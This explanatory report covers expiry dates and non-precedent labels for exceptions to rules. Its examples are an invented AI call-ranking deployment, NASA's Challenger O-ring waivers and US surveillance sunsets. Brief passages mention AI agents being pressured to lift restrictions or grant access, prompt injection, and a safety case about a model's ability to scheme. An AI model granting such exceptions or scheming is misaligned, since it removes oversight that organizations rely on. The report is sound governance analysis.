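# Time limits and non-precedent labels for exceptional AI deployment decisions

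## What time limits and non-precedent labels are meant to prevent

An exception is a decision to allow something in a single case that an organization's rules forbid, or to skip a step they require. Exceptions tend to last and to spread, and the people who grant them have two common safeguards against this. A time limit gives the approval an end date, and a non-precedent label states in writing that nobody may use the decision as a reason for deciding a later case the same way. Legislatures, courts and government agencies used both safeguards long before anyone wrote rules for AI. The same problem now comes up when a government or company wants to deploy an AI system before the system has met the conditions in the rules. Most of the evidence on how well the safeguards work still comes from outside AI.

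In an invented case, a regional ambulance service has a rule that no AI system may rank emergency calls by urgency until it has passed a safety test. In the six-month test, an outside reviewer runs the system on 20,000 recorded calls and counts the strokes and cardiac arrests it ranks too low. Two months into the test, a fire destroys one of the service's two dispatch rooms, and callers start waiting on hold for minutes at a time. On March 1 the director approves the system for live use for 90 days, until May 30, with four months of testing left. The decision is easy to defend, because a caller the system ranks wrongly may still be better off than one nobody answers.

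### How an exception becomes routine

Normalization happens when an exception becomes the expected way of acting. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the idea its best-known name, the normalization of deviance, in a study of NASA's decisions before the 1986 *Challenger* accident. It could happen in the ambulance service in several ways, none of which requires anyone to act in bad faith.

The most mundane way for an exceptional approval to become permanent is that nobody ends it. Suppose the director had written "until further notice" instead of a date. When the burned room reopens in August, the reason for the approval is gone, but ending it would take a memo, a meeting and a week of new rosters, while leaving it in place would take no work.

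Meanwhile, other people ask for the same treatment. The manager of the service's nurse advice line, short of staff because of influenza, also wants to use an untested system. A rival vendor, whose product is three months into the same test, asks why it has to wait. They can cite a respectable principle from *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017), in which the Administrative Conference of the United States advised federal agencies to treat similarly situated parties alike when they approve exceptions, unless there are extenuating circumstances. But people can disagree about who is similarly situated. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, calls the maxim that like cases deserve like treatment close to a useless tautology until someone says what makes cases alike. The rival vendor will say that the cases are alike because both systems are untested and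 would save time, and the director will reply that only one of them involves a fire.

Dependence is harder to notice as it builds up. By late April the service has moved eight dispatchers to other work, let its contract for temporary staff lapse, and trained its new recruits only on the screen that shows the system's ranking. Callers have got used to a quick answer. By May, switching off the system that relieved an emergency in March would cause a new one. Something similar happens with public spending. *Unintended Legislative Inertia* (Eyal-Cohen, 2021) follows a large public subsidy that lawmakers adopted as a local fix for a temporary problem. The subsidy grew in scope and size until it became exceedingly difficult to repeal.

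Ninety days without a known death from a wrong ranking is weak evidence of safety and does not replace the missing test. Suppose the system handled 300 cardiac arrests in that time and missed none. A system that misses one in a hundred would still produce a clean run of that length about one time in twenty, and this calculation assumes that somebody would have noticed every miss. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) list "false assurance from prior success" among four mechanisms behind past disasters, and argue that it now operates among developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time). In their account, the burden of proof gradually shifts from the people who want to go ahead, who must show that it is safe, to the people who want to stop, who must show that it is dangerous.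 The programmer Simon Willison quotes a similar warning from the security researcher Johann Rehberger about systems that let AI output trigger consequential actions. Because nothing goes wrong most of the time, organizations drop human oversight on the grounds that "it worked last time," although they have seen only the absence of a successful attack.

Finally, at the yearly revision of the service's rulebook, a committee member points out that three phone lines now use AI ranking and that none waited for the test. The committee changes "required" to "recommended," so nobody needs an exception anymore.

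That last step can be justified, depending on why the committee changed its mind. The Administrative Conference of the United States recommends that an agency consider revising a regulation after approving a large number of similar exceptions, because the requests may be a sign that the rule is outdated. For AI companies' safety policies, Barkett and colleagues propose a rough test of whether revisions reflect learning or normalization. Revisions that reflect learning should follow new safety information, while those that reflect normalization should follow competitive events. By that standard, the ambulance committee's decision would be well justified if it had the reviewer's results, and poorly justified if it had only a count of the phone lines.

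### What each safeguard does

A time-limited authorization is an approval that ends on a stated date or event, called its expiry date, unless someone renews it. A renewal is a new decision to extend the approval. In legislation, an expiry date is usually called a sunset clause. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen observes in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that temporary and permanent laws differ only in their default rule, meaning what happens if nobody does anything. Because passing a law takes time and effort, the difference is large in practice. If the ambulance service's system is approved "until further notice," anyone who wants to stop it has to get a decision from the director, whereas under a 90-day limit, anyone who wants to keep it has to get one.

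Gersen traces the case for this arrangement to Alexander Hamilton's defense, in the *Federalist Papers*, of the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. Hamilton expected the limit to force legislators to deliberate again and vote in front of their constituents, and to give the opposition an occasion to warn the public at each vote. Gersen is less certain of these effects. Legislators may find a temporary measure easier to pass than a permanent one, and may look at it less closely at renewal. If so, a series of short approvals could keep a bad policy going.

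An expiry date directly prevents an approval from continuing indefinitely. It helps less against dependence, though a service that expects the approval to end on May 30 has a reason to keep its temporary-staff contract. It cannot undo habits that have already formed. *After the sunset*, a law article, argues that temporary laws continue to affect behavior after they lapse, including behavior that never depended on enforcement. Similarly, dispatchers who spent three months deferring to a ranking may be slower to trust their own judgment once the ranking is gone.

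A calendar date is also a crude limit for software that changes. If the vendor replaces the model on day 40, the director's reasons for accepting the risk may no longer hold, even if the exception has not expired. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a comparison of aviation certification with AI governance, cites DO-330, an aviation standard that defines which changes require a software tool to qualify again and places the burden of proof on the applicant. The paper finds no AI governance instrument that meets its standard for stating conditions of validity, and describes the default as implicit permanence.

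The other safeguard, the non-precedent label, is a written statement that nobody may use a decision as a reason for deciding later cases the same way. A precedent here means an earlier decision that people treat as a reason to decide a similar case alike, whether or not it binds them. With the label in place, the rival vendor may still apply, but it has to make a case from its own facts and can't argue that "you let the others do it." When the committee revises the rulebook, the label should also prevent it from treating the March approval as a sign that the service has changed its policy.

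Some AI companies have built their reviews around consulting past decisions, which gives a non-precedent label a purpose. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated outline of an internal procedure, compares the use of precedents to case law and notes that a decision can become a new precedent. At Microsoft, staff who assess a proposed use check similar past cases for guidance, according to the company's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*. Harder cases go to a committee on sensitive uses, which also weighs precedent, according to the history *Aether Committee*. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses between July 2025 and June 2026, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features. Those are ordinary reviews rather than exceptions, but they suggest how many teams might come across an earlier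 decision and want the same one.

The label doesn't make two cases different. If the nurse advice line also burned down, its manager would have the same reasons the director originally had, and refusing the manager's request because of the label alone would be arbitrary. The label therefore needs a stated reason narrow enough to show which later cases really are alike. It also doesn't limit how long an approval lasts, so an approval that sets no precedent can still run for ten years.

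Neither safeguard, by itself, stops people from treating an uneventful run as proof of safety. An expiry date guarantees at most another review, and on May 30 the reviewers will be looking at 90 days without incident. To prevent that mistake, the approval needs a condition on renewal. Barkett and colleagues recommend the equivalent for staged releases of AI systems. Under their proposal, moving to the next stage would require positive evidence of safety, and the people with authority to halt a release would be independent of those with authority to ship it.

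### What a complete record contains

Most of these protections depend on what the director writes down on March 1. A complete record has nine parts, shown here as the ambulance service might fill them in.

| Part | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Rule set aside | No AI system ranks emergency calls before it passes the safety test |
| Reason | Fire has closed one of two dispatch rooms; callers wait up to six minutes |
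| Scope | Emergency calls to the remaining room; the vendor's current model version only |
| Approver | The director, under a power that the rule itself gives |
| Added safeguards | A dispatcher confirms every low ranking; the reviewer sends interim results every two weeks |
| Expiry | May 30, the reopening of the second room or a change of model version, whichever comes first |
| Renewal test | One renewal of 30 days, and only if interim results show no more missed cardiac arrests than human dispatchers have |
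| Non-precedent label | Nobody may cite this decision in support of another application |
| People to inform | Dispatchers, the health ministry, other vendors under test, the public |

The approver's entry makes this exception a waiver, meaning one that an official grants in writing under a power the rule itself confers. (The Administrative Conference of the United States uses the word a little more narrowly, for cases where Congress has expressly authorized an agency to excuse someone, and says "exemption" where the authority is only implied.) The Conference also wants agencies to announce how long each waiver lasts, "even if indefinite," and to explain individual decisions in writing, publicly where they can. Publication has a drawback for the director, because the rival vendor would learn that the exception exists. But the vendor would probably hear of it anyway, and without publication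 would have no stated reason to argue with.

Naming the approver matters more once AI systems handle requests for exceptions. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) considers incidents in which someone asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, to lift a restriction or grant temporary access. Urgency, ambiguity and social pressure then combine to normalize exceptions that are hard to reverse. According to the paper, the model's developer cannot know who in the customer's organization may grant the exception, whether it should expire automatically, or what evidence an auditor will need. The customer therefore has to settle these questions beforehand.

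The safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, is a useful model for the expiry and the renewal test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme, or covertly pursue its own goals. The paper recommends that reviewers ask how long a safety case stays valid and why. It also recommends that the case describe what observed behavior would invalidate it, because the developer is actively working to build many of the abilities that the argument relies on the model lacking. The ambulance director could similarly set in advance how many wrong rankings would end the approval early.

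### Pilots, rule changes and reclassification

A pilot, like the 90-day deployment, is temporary and comes before full approval, but an organization runs a pilot to learn something. It therefore chooses a small scale and decides beforehand what to measure, usually under terms that the rules already provide. The ambulance service switched its system on because it needed the capacity, and used it for every call that reached the remaining room. If the director started calling the deployment a pilot in week ten, that would not add the measurements that a pilot plans from the start.

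A rule change applies to everyone from then on, whereas an exception leaves the rule in place for the next applicant. Changing a rule also tends to involve more people. The Administrative Conference of the United States points out that when a federal agency amends a regulation, the required notice-and-comment period lets the public take part, which is one reason to prefer an amendment to a long series of waivers.

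Reclassification, which means avoiding a rule by deciding that the case falls outside its scope, is harder to see. The director might conclude that the system only "supports" dispatchers and doesn't "rank" calls. The same software would then go live on the same morning with no approver, expiry date or label, because officially no exception was made. A demanding procedure for exceptions probably makes reclassification more tempting, since describing the system differently avoids the work of completing the nine-part record.

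### How much evidence comes from AI

Both safeguards come from law and administration. Legislatures have long used expiry dates. Gersen reports that by the mid-1770s most American colonial legislatures had standing committees to report on the renewal of temporary laws. No published study appears to measure whether an expiry date or a non-precedent label changes what happens after an exceptional AI deployment. Barkett and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual rather than empirical, and concede that the record of AI companies so far fits both normalization and organizations learning under difficult conditions.

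The closest measurement is of everyday permissions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a study by the AI company Anthropic of people who use its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience. This shows approval becoming a habit on a large scale, but it may also reflect reasonable trust in a tool that has proved reliable, and users didn't have to override a safety rule to grant that autonomy.

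There is weak evidence from the related field of misinformation regulation that expiry dates help end exceptional measures. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of the world's rules on misinformation, found sunset clauses and mandatory reviews uncommon except in measures adopted in response to COVID-19. Many of those emergency measures had fixed expiry dates, and they make up a substantial share of the 34 instruments that the survey classes as repealed or withdrawn. The expiry dates may have caused the measures to end, but the pandemic emergency also ended, and governments might have dropped them anyway.

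## NASA's flight-by-flight waivers before the Challenger accident

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. NASA had known for years that gas was damaging the rubber seals in these joints. In July 1985 a manager formally made one form of the damage a reason not to launch, then waived that restriction one flight at a time. The waivers became routine even though a single flight is about the shortest time limit an approval can have.

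### The joint and its rating

Most of the record comes from the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (June 1986). Each shuttle booster was a stack of steel cases. Where two cases met, a lip on one fitted into a slot on the other, and two rubber O-rings closed the gap between them. The designers intended ignition pressure to push the primary ring into the gap and seal it, with the secondary ring as a backup. A layer of putty shielded both rings, and neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch them.

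In a 1977 test, engineers filled a case with water under high pressure, and the joint bent open instead of closing, which could leave the secondary (backup) ring with nothing to press against. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called the design unacceptable. Thiokol disagreed, and the basic design did not change.

NASA rated components by what would happen if they failed. The complete failure of a component rated Criticality 1 or 1R could destroy the shuttle or kill its crew, but only 1R components had a backup. The joint was first rated 1R, and Marshall changed the rating to 1 on December 17, 1982, after more tests. Under the new rating, the joint no longer met the shuttle program's requirement that such systems allow the mission to end safely after one failure.

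NASA dealt with the conflict by granting a waiver. L. Michael Weeks, an associate administrator at headquarters, signed it on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth shuttle flight. Two NASA officials said in interviews that its purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this. It was a standing waiver, so later flights needed no new decision about the missing backup.

### From the first burned ring to the launch constraint

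Engineers found the first burned O-ring in November 1981, after the second shuttle flight. Gas had eroded it to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody mentioned this at the top-level review before the next flight.

More damage appeared in February 1984, and this time Thiokol argued that flights could continue despite it. The company calculated that erosion could go no deeper than 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed in a laboratory test. NASA kept flying on the basis of that margin. In January 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, engineers found soot behind primary rings in both boosters. Thiokol concluded that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable."

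The calculation proved wrong that June, when inspectors took apart the nozzle joint of a booster that had flown in April and found that the primary ring had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had begun to erode the secondary ring.

Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint, which took effect in July. Under a 1980 Marshall procedure, a launch constraint was an open problem that blocked a launch until engineers had fixed it or had good reason to conclude it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy described a milder requirement when he testified to the Rogers Commission in May 1986. He said a constraint meant presenting the latest data at the Flight Readiness Review, the series of meetings that cleared each launch, and checking that the damage was still "within our experience base."

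### Six waivers, and a seventh that nobody recorded

Marshall's tracking system shows that the constraint was lifted for six flights in a row, and the Commission's table lists the O-ring damage engineers found after each flight.

| Flight | Launch | Condition of the rings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 51-F | July 29, 1985 | Signs of heat on a nozzle ring |
| 51-I | August 27, 1985 | Erosion of a nozzle ring in two places |
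| 51-J | October 3, 1985 | No damage |
| 61-A | October 30, 1985 | Erosion at a nozzle; gas past the primary ring in two joints between cases |
| 61-B | November 26, 1985 | Erosion at both nozzles; gas past one primary ring |
| 61-C | January 12, 1986 | Erosion at a nozzle and in a joint between cases; gas past a nozzle ring |

Jim Thomas, an engineer in Marshall's rocket motor office, initialed each entry, but Mulloy told the Commission that he himself was ultimately responsible. Mulloy had therefore imposed the restriction and repeatedly lifted it while also being accountable for having the boosters ready on time.

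NASA's rules required launch constraints to be reported to his superior Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager in Houston. But according to the Rogers Commission, neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, had heard of the constraint or the six waivers when they reviewed *Challenger*'s flight. Thiokol's witnesses said they hadn't heard of the constraint either, although the company's letters cited the number of the record that contained it. Officials at headquarters did know about the erosion itself, because Thiokol and Marshall had briefed them in August 1985. The Commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight.

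*Challenger*'s last flight had no recorded waiver. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although the company was still looking for a solution. Its engineer Brian Russell told the Commission he wrote the request "because I was asked to do it," and recalled that Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems off the list. On January 23, five days before the launch, Marshall staff marked the problem closed. Mulloy called the entry an error and maintained that the constraint had remained in force and that he had waived it for *Challenger* too. There are therefore six recorded waivers, plus a seventh according to Mulloy. The requirement to renew the waiver before every flight had come to depend on the tracking list being accurate.

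The recorded waivers had engineering reasons behind them. For the first one, Marshall's engineers noted that a nozzle ring had survived 0.125 inches of erosion in a test, and that their model predicted at most 0.075 inches on the secondary ring. They had also raised the pressure of the leak check to reveal a faulty primary ring before launch. But the test for renewing a waiver was weak. Mulloy asked whether new damage fell within past experience, and the range of past damage could widen each time a damaged ring held.

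The constraint also applied to the nozzle joint, whereas *Challenger*'s booster failed at a field joint, one of those between the case segments. Marshall's record for field-joint erosion listed "none" under launch constraints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why a result that had discredited the nozzle analysis hadn't made him doubt the similar analysis for the field joint. Mulloy answered that a burned secondary ring was a new and more serious event, and that the field joints were already getting the stricter leak check.

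### Vaughan's explanation

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines how competent engineers came to accept this. Her later chapter in NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* summarizes the process. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle, and something unexpected happened on every flight, so one burned ring didn't stand out. Engineers examined it, calculated a safety margin and concluded that the joint could tolerate even more damage. That first acceptance "set a precedent on which future decisions were based."

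The evidence that followed was easy to explain away. Some of it was mixed. A flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. The clean flight of October 1985 fits this pattern. Other evidence was weak because the bad results came in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them again. Thiokol, for example, partly attributed the damage of January 1985 to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually, damage was so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the machine was working as predicted.

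Vaughan adds two conditions that kept the process going. First, budget cuts and launch schedules had produced what she calls a culture of production, in which NASA would halt flights over an obvious danger, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to study an ambiguous one at length. Second, senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information, which she calls structural secrecy. A review that receives only the project's conclusion that a risk is acceptable will tend to confirm it, even if no one is hiding anything.

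If Vaughan is right, a non-precedent label on the waivers would have had little effect unless Marshall had also changed how it decided on renewals. Mulloy judged each flight by comparing it with earlier ones. To obey a label, he would have had to justify the next launch without relying on the last one, and he might have found that nobody understood the joint well enough to do so.

### Did the managers know?

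Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. In passages that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes, she recalls picking out the most controversial apparent rule violations and finding that they were "completely in accordance with NASA rules." In her view, the commissioners had mistaken a formal waiver procedure for reckless disregard for requirements. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, had called the decisions "a kind of Russian roulette." Vaughan disagrees, arguing that the engineers and managers believed their analysis and that none of them thought they were gambling.

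The Commission judged the managers much more harshly. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes its conclusion as being that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous. On this view, they took a risk they could see because they had flights to launch. Parts of the record support this. The program manager was not told about the constraint, which broke a NASA requirement and is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone followed the rules. Some engineers also doubted that the joints were safe. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his company in July 1985 that a similar failure in a field joint could kill a crew. His colleague Robert Ebeling came to think that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it solved the problem.

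On the evening before the launch, with temperatures near freezing in the forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F. NASA's managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it over the engineers' objections. Vaughan agrees that schedule pressure shaped the managers' thinking that night, and that they asked the engineers to prove the flight unsafe, although the usual requirement was to prove it safe. Aldrich later recalled frustration over repeated delays in the weeks before the accident, but denied that the press could have goaded NASA into launching.

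Vaughan's account seems to fit the six waivers better, since they came with written technical reasons. The critics have the stronger case for December 1985, when Marshall wanted to close a problem that nobody had solved. The two accounts call for different renewal procedures. If the managers knowingly took the risk, it would have helped to give the decision to someone with no schedule to meet. If they believed their analysis, a new approver reading it would probably have signed too, so the procedure needed someone who could run independent tests.

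### What 24 safe flights proved

After the accident, NASA officials defended the launch criteria on the grounds that they had always worked before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*. That record covered the program's 24 flights before *Challenger*'s last.

Suppose every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in the loss of the shuttle, and that the flights are independent. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)^24, which equals 0.05 when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 0.117. A shuttle with a loss rate of nearly 12 percent would therefore still have completed 24 safe flights in a row one time in twenty. At the 95 percent confidence level, the record could not rule out one loss in every nine flights, although the true rate could have been far lower. At the same level, the six flights under waiver, taken alone, are compatible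 with a loss rate of up to 39 percent.

These figures make the record look better than it was, because the flights took place at different temperatures. The Rogers Commission compared damage with the temperature of the joints. Of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, three had heat damage to field-joint rings, while all four flights at 63°F or colder had it. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be only about 1 in 300. On the eve of the launch, the managers had looked only at the flights with damage, which showed no pattern. *Challenger*'s joints were at about 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight. The managers could have learned a good deal about the risk of such a cold launch from the burned rings, but almost nothing from the fact that the 24 earlier flights had been safe.

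### Columbia

According to Vaughan's *System Effects*, the Commission told NASA after the accident to write rules for launch constraints and keep records of its flight reviews. NASA reexamined its entire list of critical items and opened every level of review to engineers, who had previously attended only the lower ones. It also set up a safety office at headquarters. But the safety offices at the individual centers still got their funding from the programs they were supposed to check, and budget cuts eroded other improvements.

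On February 1, 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up during re-entry because a piece of insulating foam had struck it during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had come to accept foam losses as part of shuttle missions, though they violated the design requirements. According to Vaughan, who worked on the investigation, this differed from *Challenger* because NASA had expected some damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles from the start and had budgeted for repairs. After the first flight in 1981, it therefore treated foam damage as a maintenance matter. Vaughan found no trail of memos raising concerns like Boisjoly's. NASA's approach was closer to reclassifying the damage than to granting a series of exceptions, since damage treated as maintenance doesn't need a new decision before each launch.

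The board wanted to take the power to grant waivers away from the people who needed them. It wrote in its executive summary, which Spaceflight Now published, that a safer shuttle organization would have an independent technical authority with complete control over requirements and any waivers to them. Graham Warwick quoted a board member, Stephen Turcotte, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Mulloy would have had to ask such an authority for his six waivers instead of granting them himself. The authority would still have needed its own evidence about the rings to avoid relying on Marshall's analysis, as other reviewers did.

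### From O-rings to AI systems

Johann Rehberger, the security researcher whose warning Willison quotes, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a 2025 essay on the blog Embrace The Red. Rehberger uses the term for a gradual over-reliance on the output of large language models, especially in AI agents, and argues that these models are unreliable components that system designers shouldn't trust. Willison connects this with prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Willison had long wondered whether anyone would take the danger seriously before an attack caused real economic harm and made headlines.

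The essay relies on an analogy and doesn't measure how fast trust grows or how often it proves misplaced. The calculation for the shuttle would also overstate the safety of an AI system that someone might attack. It assumes the chance of failure stays the same from one trial to the next, whereas an attacker can wait until a system has access to something worth stealing.

The comparison with NASA is weak when it comes to rules. NASA's specification did not allow the O-rings to burn, and the waivers showed investigators who had signed each one and when. A company that lets an AI agent act on its own may never have written down what the agent must not do, so its staff can come to rely on the agent a little more each month without asking anyone for an exception.

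## Expiry dates on US surveillance powers and national emergencies

Several US surveillance powers end on a fixed date unless Congress passes a new law to keep them. A national emergency, which gives the president extra powers, ends after a year unless the president extends it, so the person who holds the powers also decides whether to renew them. Congress has rewritten some of the surveillance powers at renewal and let others lapse, while presidents have renewed the oldest emergency, over Iran, every year since 1980. Lawrence Mulloy had similar control over the launch constraint on the space shuttle's boosters, which he imposed and then waived himself for flight after flight.

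### Sixteen temporary powers

About six weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which made it easier for investigators to tap phones, demand records and share what they found. Many of its surveillance provisions were set to expire on December 31, 2005. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *USA Patriot Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005* (2006) gives the number as 16.

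The expiry clause, which the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* (2004) reproduces, had large gaps. It exempted nine sections of the surveillance title and parts of a tenth. One of the exempt sections lets agents search a home and tell the owner afterwards. Investigators could also keep using an expired power in any foreign intelligence investigation that began before the deadline, and for any offense that predated it.

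The 9/11 Commission, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, thought "a full and informed debate" on the Patriot Act would be healthy. Congress needed two short extensions of the deadline to finish that debate. In March 2006 it made 14 of the 16 expiring provisions permanent. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) describes the two that stayed temporary. Section 206 allowed roving wiretaps, which follow a suspect from one phone to the next, and section 215 let the FBI demand "any tangible thing," such as a company's records. Both amended FISA, the 1978 law under which a secret court approves spying on foreign agents. A third FISA provision, which Congress had tied to the same expiry clause in 2004, allowed surveillance of a "lone wolf," a foreign terrorism suspect with no known link to a group or government.

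For most of the powers, the first scheduled review was also the last. But the deadline gave critics leverage, and the renewal led to evidence that the FBI had misused a separate power with no expiry date, the national security letter. The FBI uses these letters to demand customer records without a judge's approval. Each of the competing renewal bills amended section 215 and addressed complaints about the letters, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). The final law let recipients of a section 215 order or a national security letter consult a lawyer and challenge the demand in court. It also ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI's use of both powers. In 2007 the inspector general reported that the FBI had understated its use of the letters to Congress and had obtained some records improperly.

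### Renewing a program that few people knew about

Congress extended the three remaining provisions four times between December 2009 and May 2011 without changing what they allowed. Throughout that period, the National Security Agency (NSA) was relying on section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, showing who called whom, when and for how long. The public learned of this from news reports in the summer of 2013 (Congressional Research Service, 2020). Members of Congress had been able to read classified summaries, but many had not seen them, and the four renewal debates took place without this information.

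The next expiry date, June 1, 2015, had a different result. In May of that year a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorized the bulk program. The judges rejected the government's argument that Congress had approved the program by renewing the law, because the public and many legislators hadn't known about the program. Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader, wanted to extend the provisions unchanged but could not find the votes even for a two-month extension, so the provisions lapsed. A day later Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection under section 215, allowed the surveillance court to hear outside lawyers, and renewed the three provisions until December 2019.

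The deadline alone can hardly explain this reform, since four earlier ones had led to nothing. Information from the leak and the court ruling also contributed. But if section 215 had been permanent, McConnell could have kept it unchanged by not scheduling a vote. Because it was about to expire, he needed a majority to renew it, and the majority wanted changes.

### The lapse of March 2020

In late 2019 Congress extended the provisions again, to March 15, 2020. The Senate passed a further 77-day extension on March 16, one day after they expired, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *The FBI's FISA Process Is Broken* (2020), and the House did not take it up. In May the Senate approved a longer renewal with some reforms and sent it back to the House. Klitenic and Serafino (2020) considered its passage there unclear in *House Expected to Consider Senate-Amended FISA Reauthorization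 Bill on May 27*. President Trump threatened a veto, and House leaders dropped the bill. The Congressional Research Service (2024) still listed the provisions as expired.

Nobody had shown that the three powers were useless. Much of the distrust came from the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, which contained 17 significant errors and omissions. The FBI had filed those applications under a different part of FISA that had no expiry date. The powers also lapsed gradually, because investigators could keep using them in investigations that were already open, and nobody outside the government could easily tell how many such investigations there were.

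### Section 702 after June 2026

Congress added Section 702 to FISA in 2008. It lets intelligence agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from US communications companies without a separate court order for each person. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). When an American writes to a target, the message goes into a database that FBI agents can search for that American's messages without a warrant. Most of the political dispute is about these searches.

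When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for such searches into law. The FBI's published count of searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* cites a finding by the Justice Department's inspector general that the FBI had put all the search reforms into practice. The renewal can't explain the whole decline, because the FBI had adopted some of the procedures before Congress required them.

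The decline may also be smaller than it looks. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes press reports of a secret ruling in which the surveillance court criticized agencies for using filtering tools to look up Americans without logging these lookups as searches. Such searches would be missing from the annual count. In April 2026, two senior senators asked the government to publish the court's latest order within 15 days, but the government had not done so by late June. Much as in 2011, Congress was being asked to renew the power while the public, at least, could not read the court's most recent assessment of it.

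Section 702 was due to expire in June. The House had voted 235–191 on April 29 to renew it until 2029, with new checks on FBI searches but no warrant requirement. On June 5 the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up that bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The House then rejected a three-week extension by 198 to 218. Locke Step, in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, attributes the defeat mainly to House Democrats' refusal to support any extension while Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, was acting director of national intelligence. Nineteen Republicans voted no because the bill lacked a warrant requirement. The law lapsed on June 12.

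The surveillance continued after Section 702 lapsed. It operates under certifications, which set out the agencies' procedures for a year at a time and need the surveillance court's approval. The court approved the latest ones on March 17, 2026. Before the lapse, the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement, pointed out that the law keeps certifications valid until they expire. The agencies can therefore continue until March 2027. Jay Clayton, the new director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial drop in the number of messages collected.

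It remains uncertain whether companies will keep cooperating. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports that some lawmakers feared companies would stop handing over data during a court challenge, though people on all sides expected such a challenge to fail. One reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), is that the surveillance court held in 2008 that orders to companies under an earlier temporary law stayed enforceable after the law had expired. Once the current certifications end, the government will generally need a court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

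This long transition protects the agencies from suddenly losing intelligence over a dispute about an appointment. It also puts the real deadline nine months after the one in the law, and both parties are now trying to choose which Congress will face it. Trump's officials want a renewal before Democrats take control in January, because the new Congress would probably demand stronger warrant rules, according to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026). One plan is to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Reform groups object that members would then have to vote on the whole bill, with no separate vote on warrants. In early December 2026, Section 702 was still lapsed, and its supporters had not secured a place for the renewal in the defense bill.

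### An emergency renewed by one signature

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 because old emergencies had never ended. A Senate committee formed in 1973 found four still in effect, the oldest of them Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933, according to the journalist Becky Little. The Act ended those four and set rules for new ones. A president must publish a declaration, send it to Congress and name the laws whose powers the government will use. The emergency ends after one year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains.

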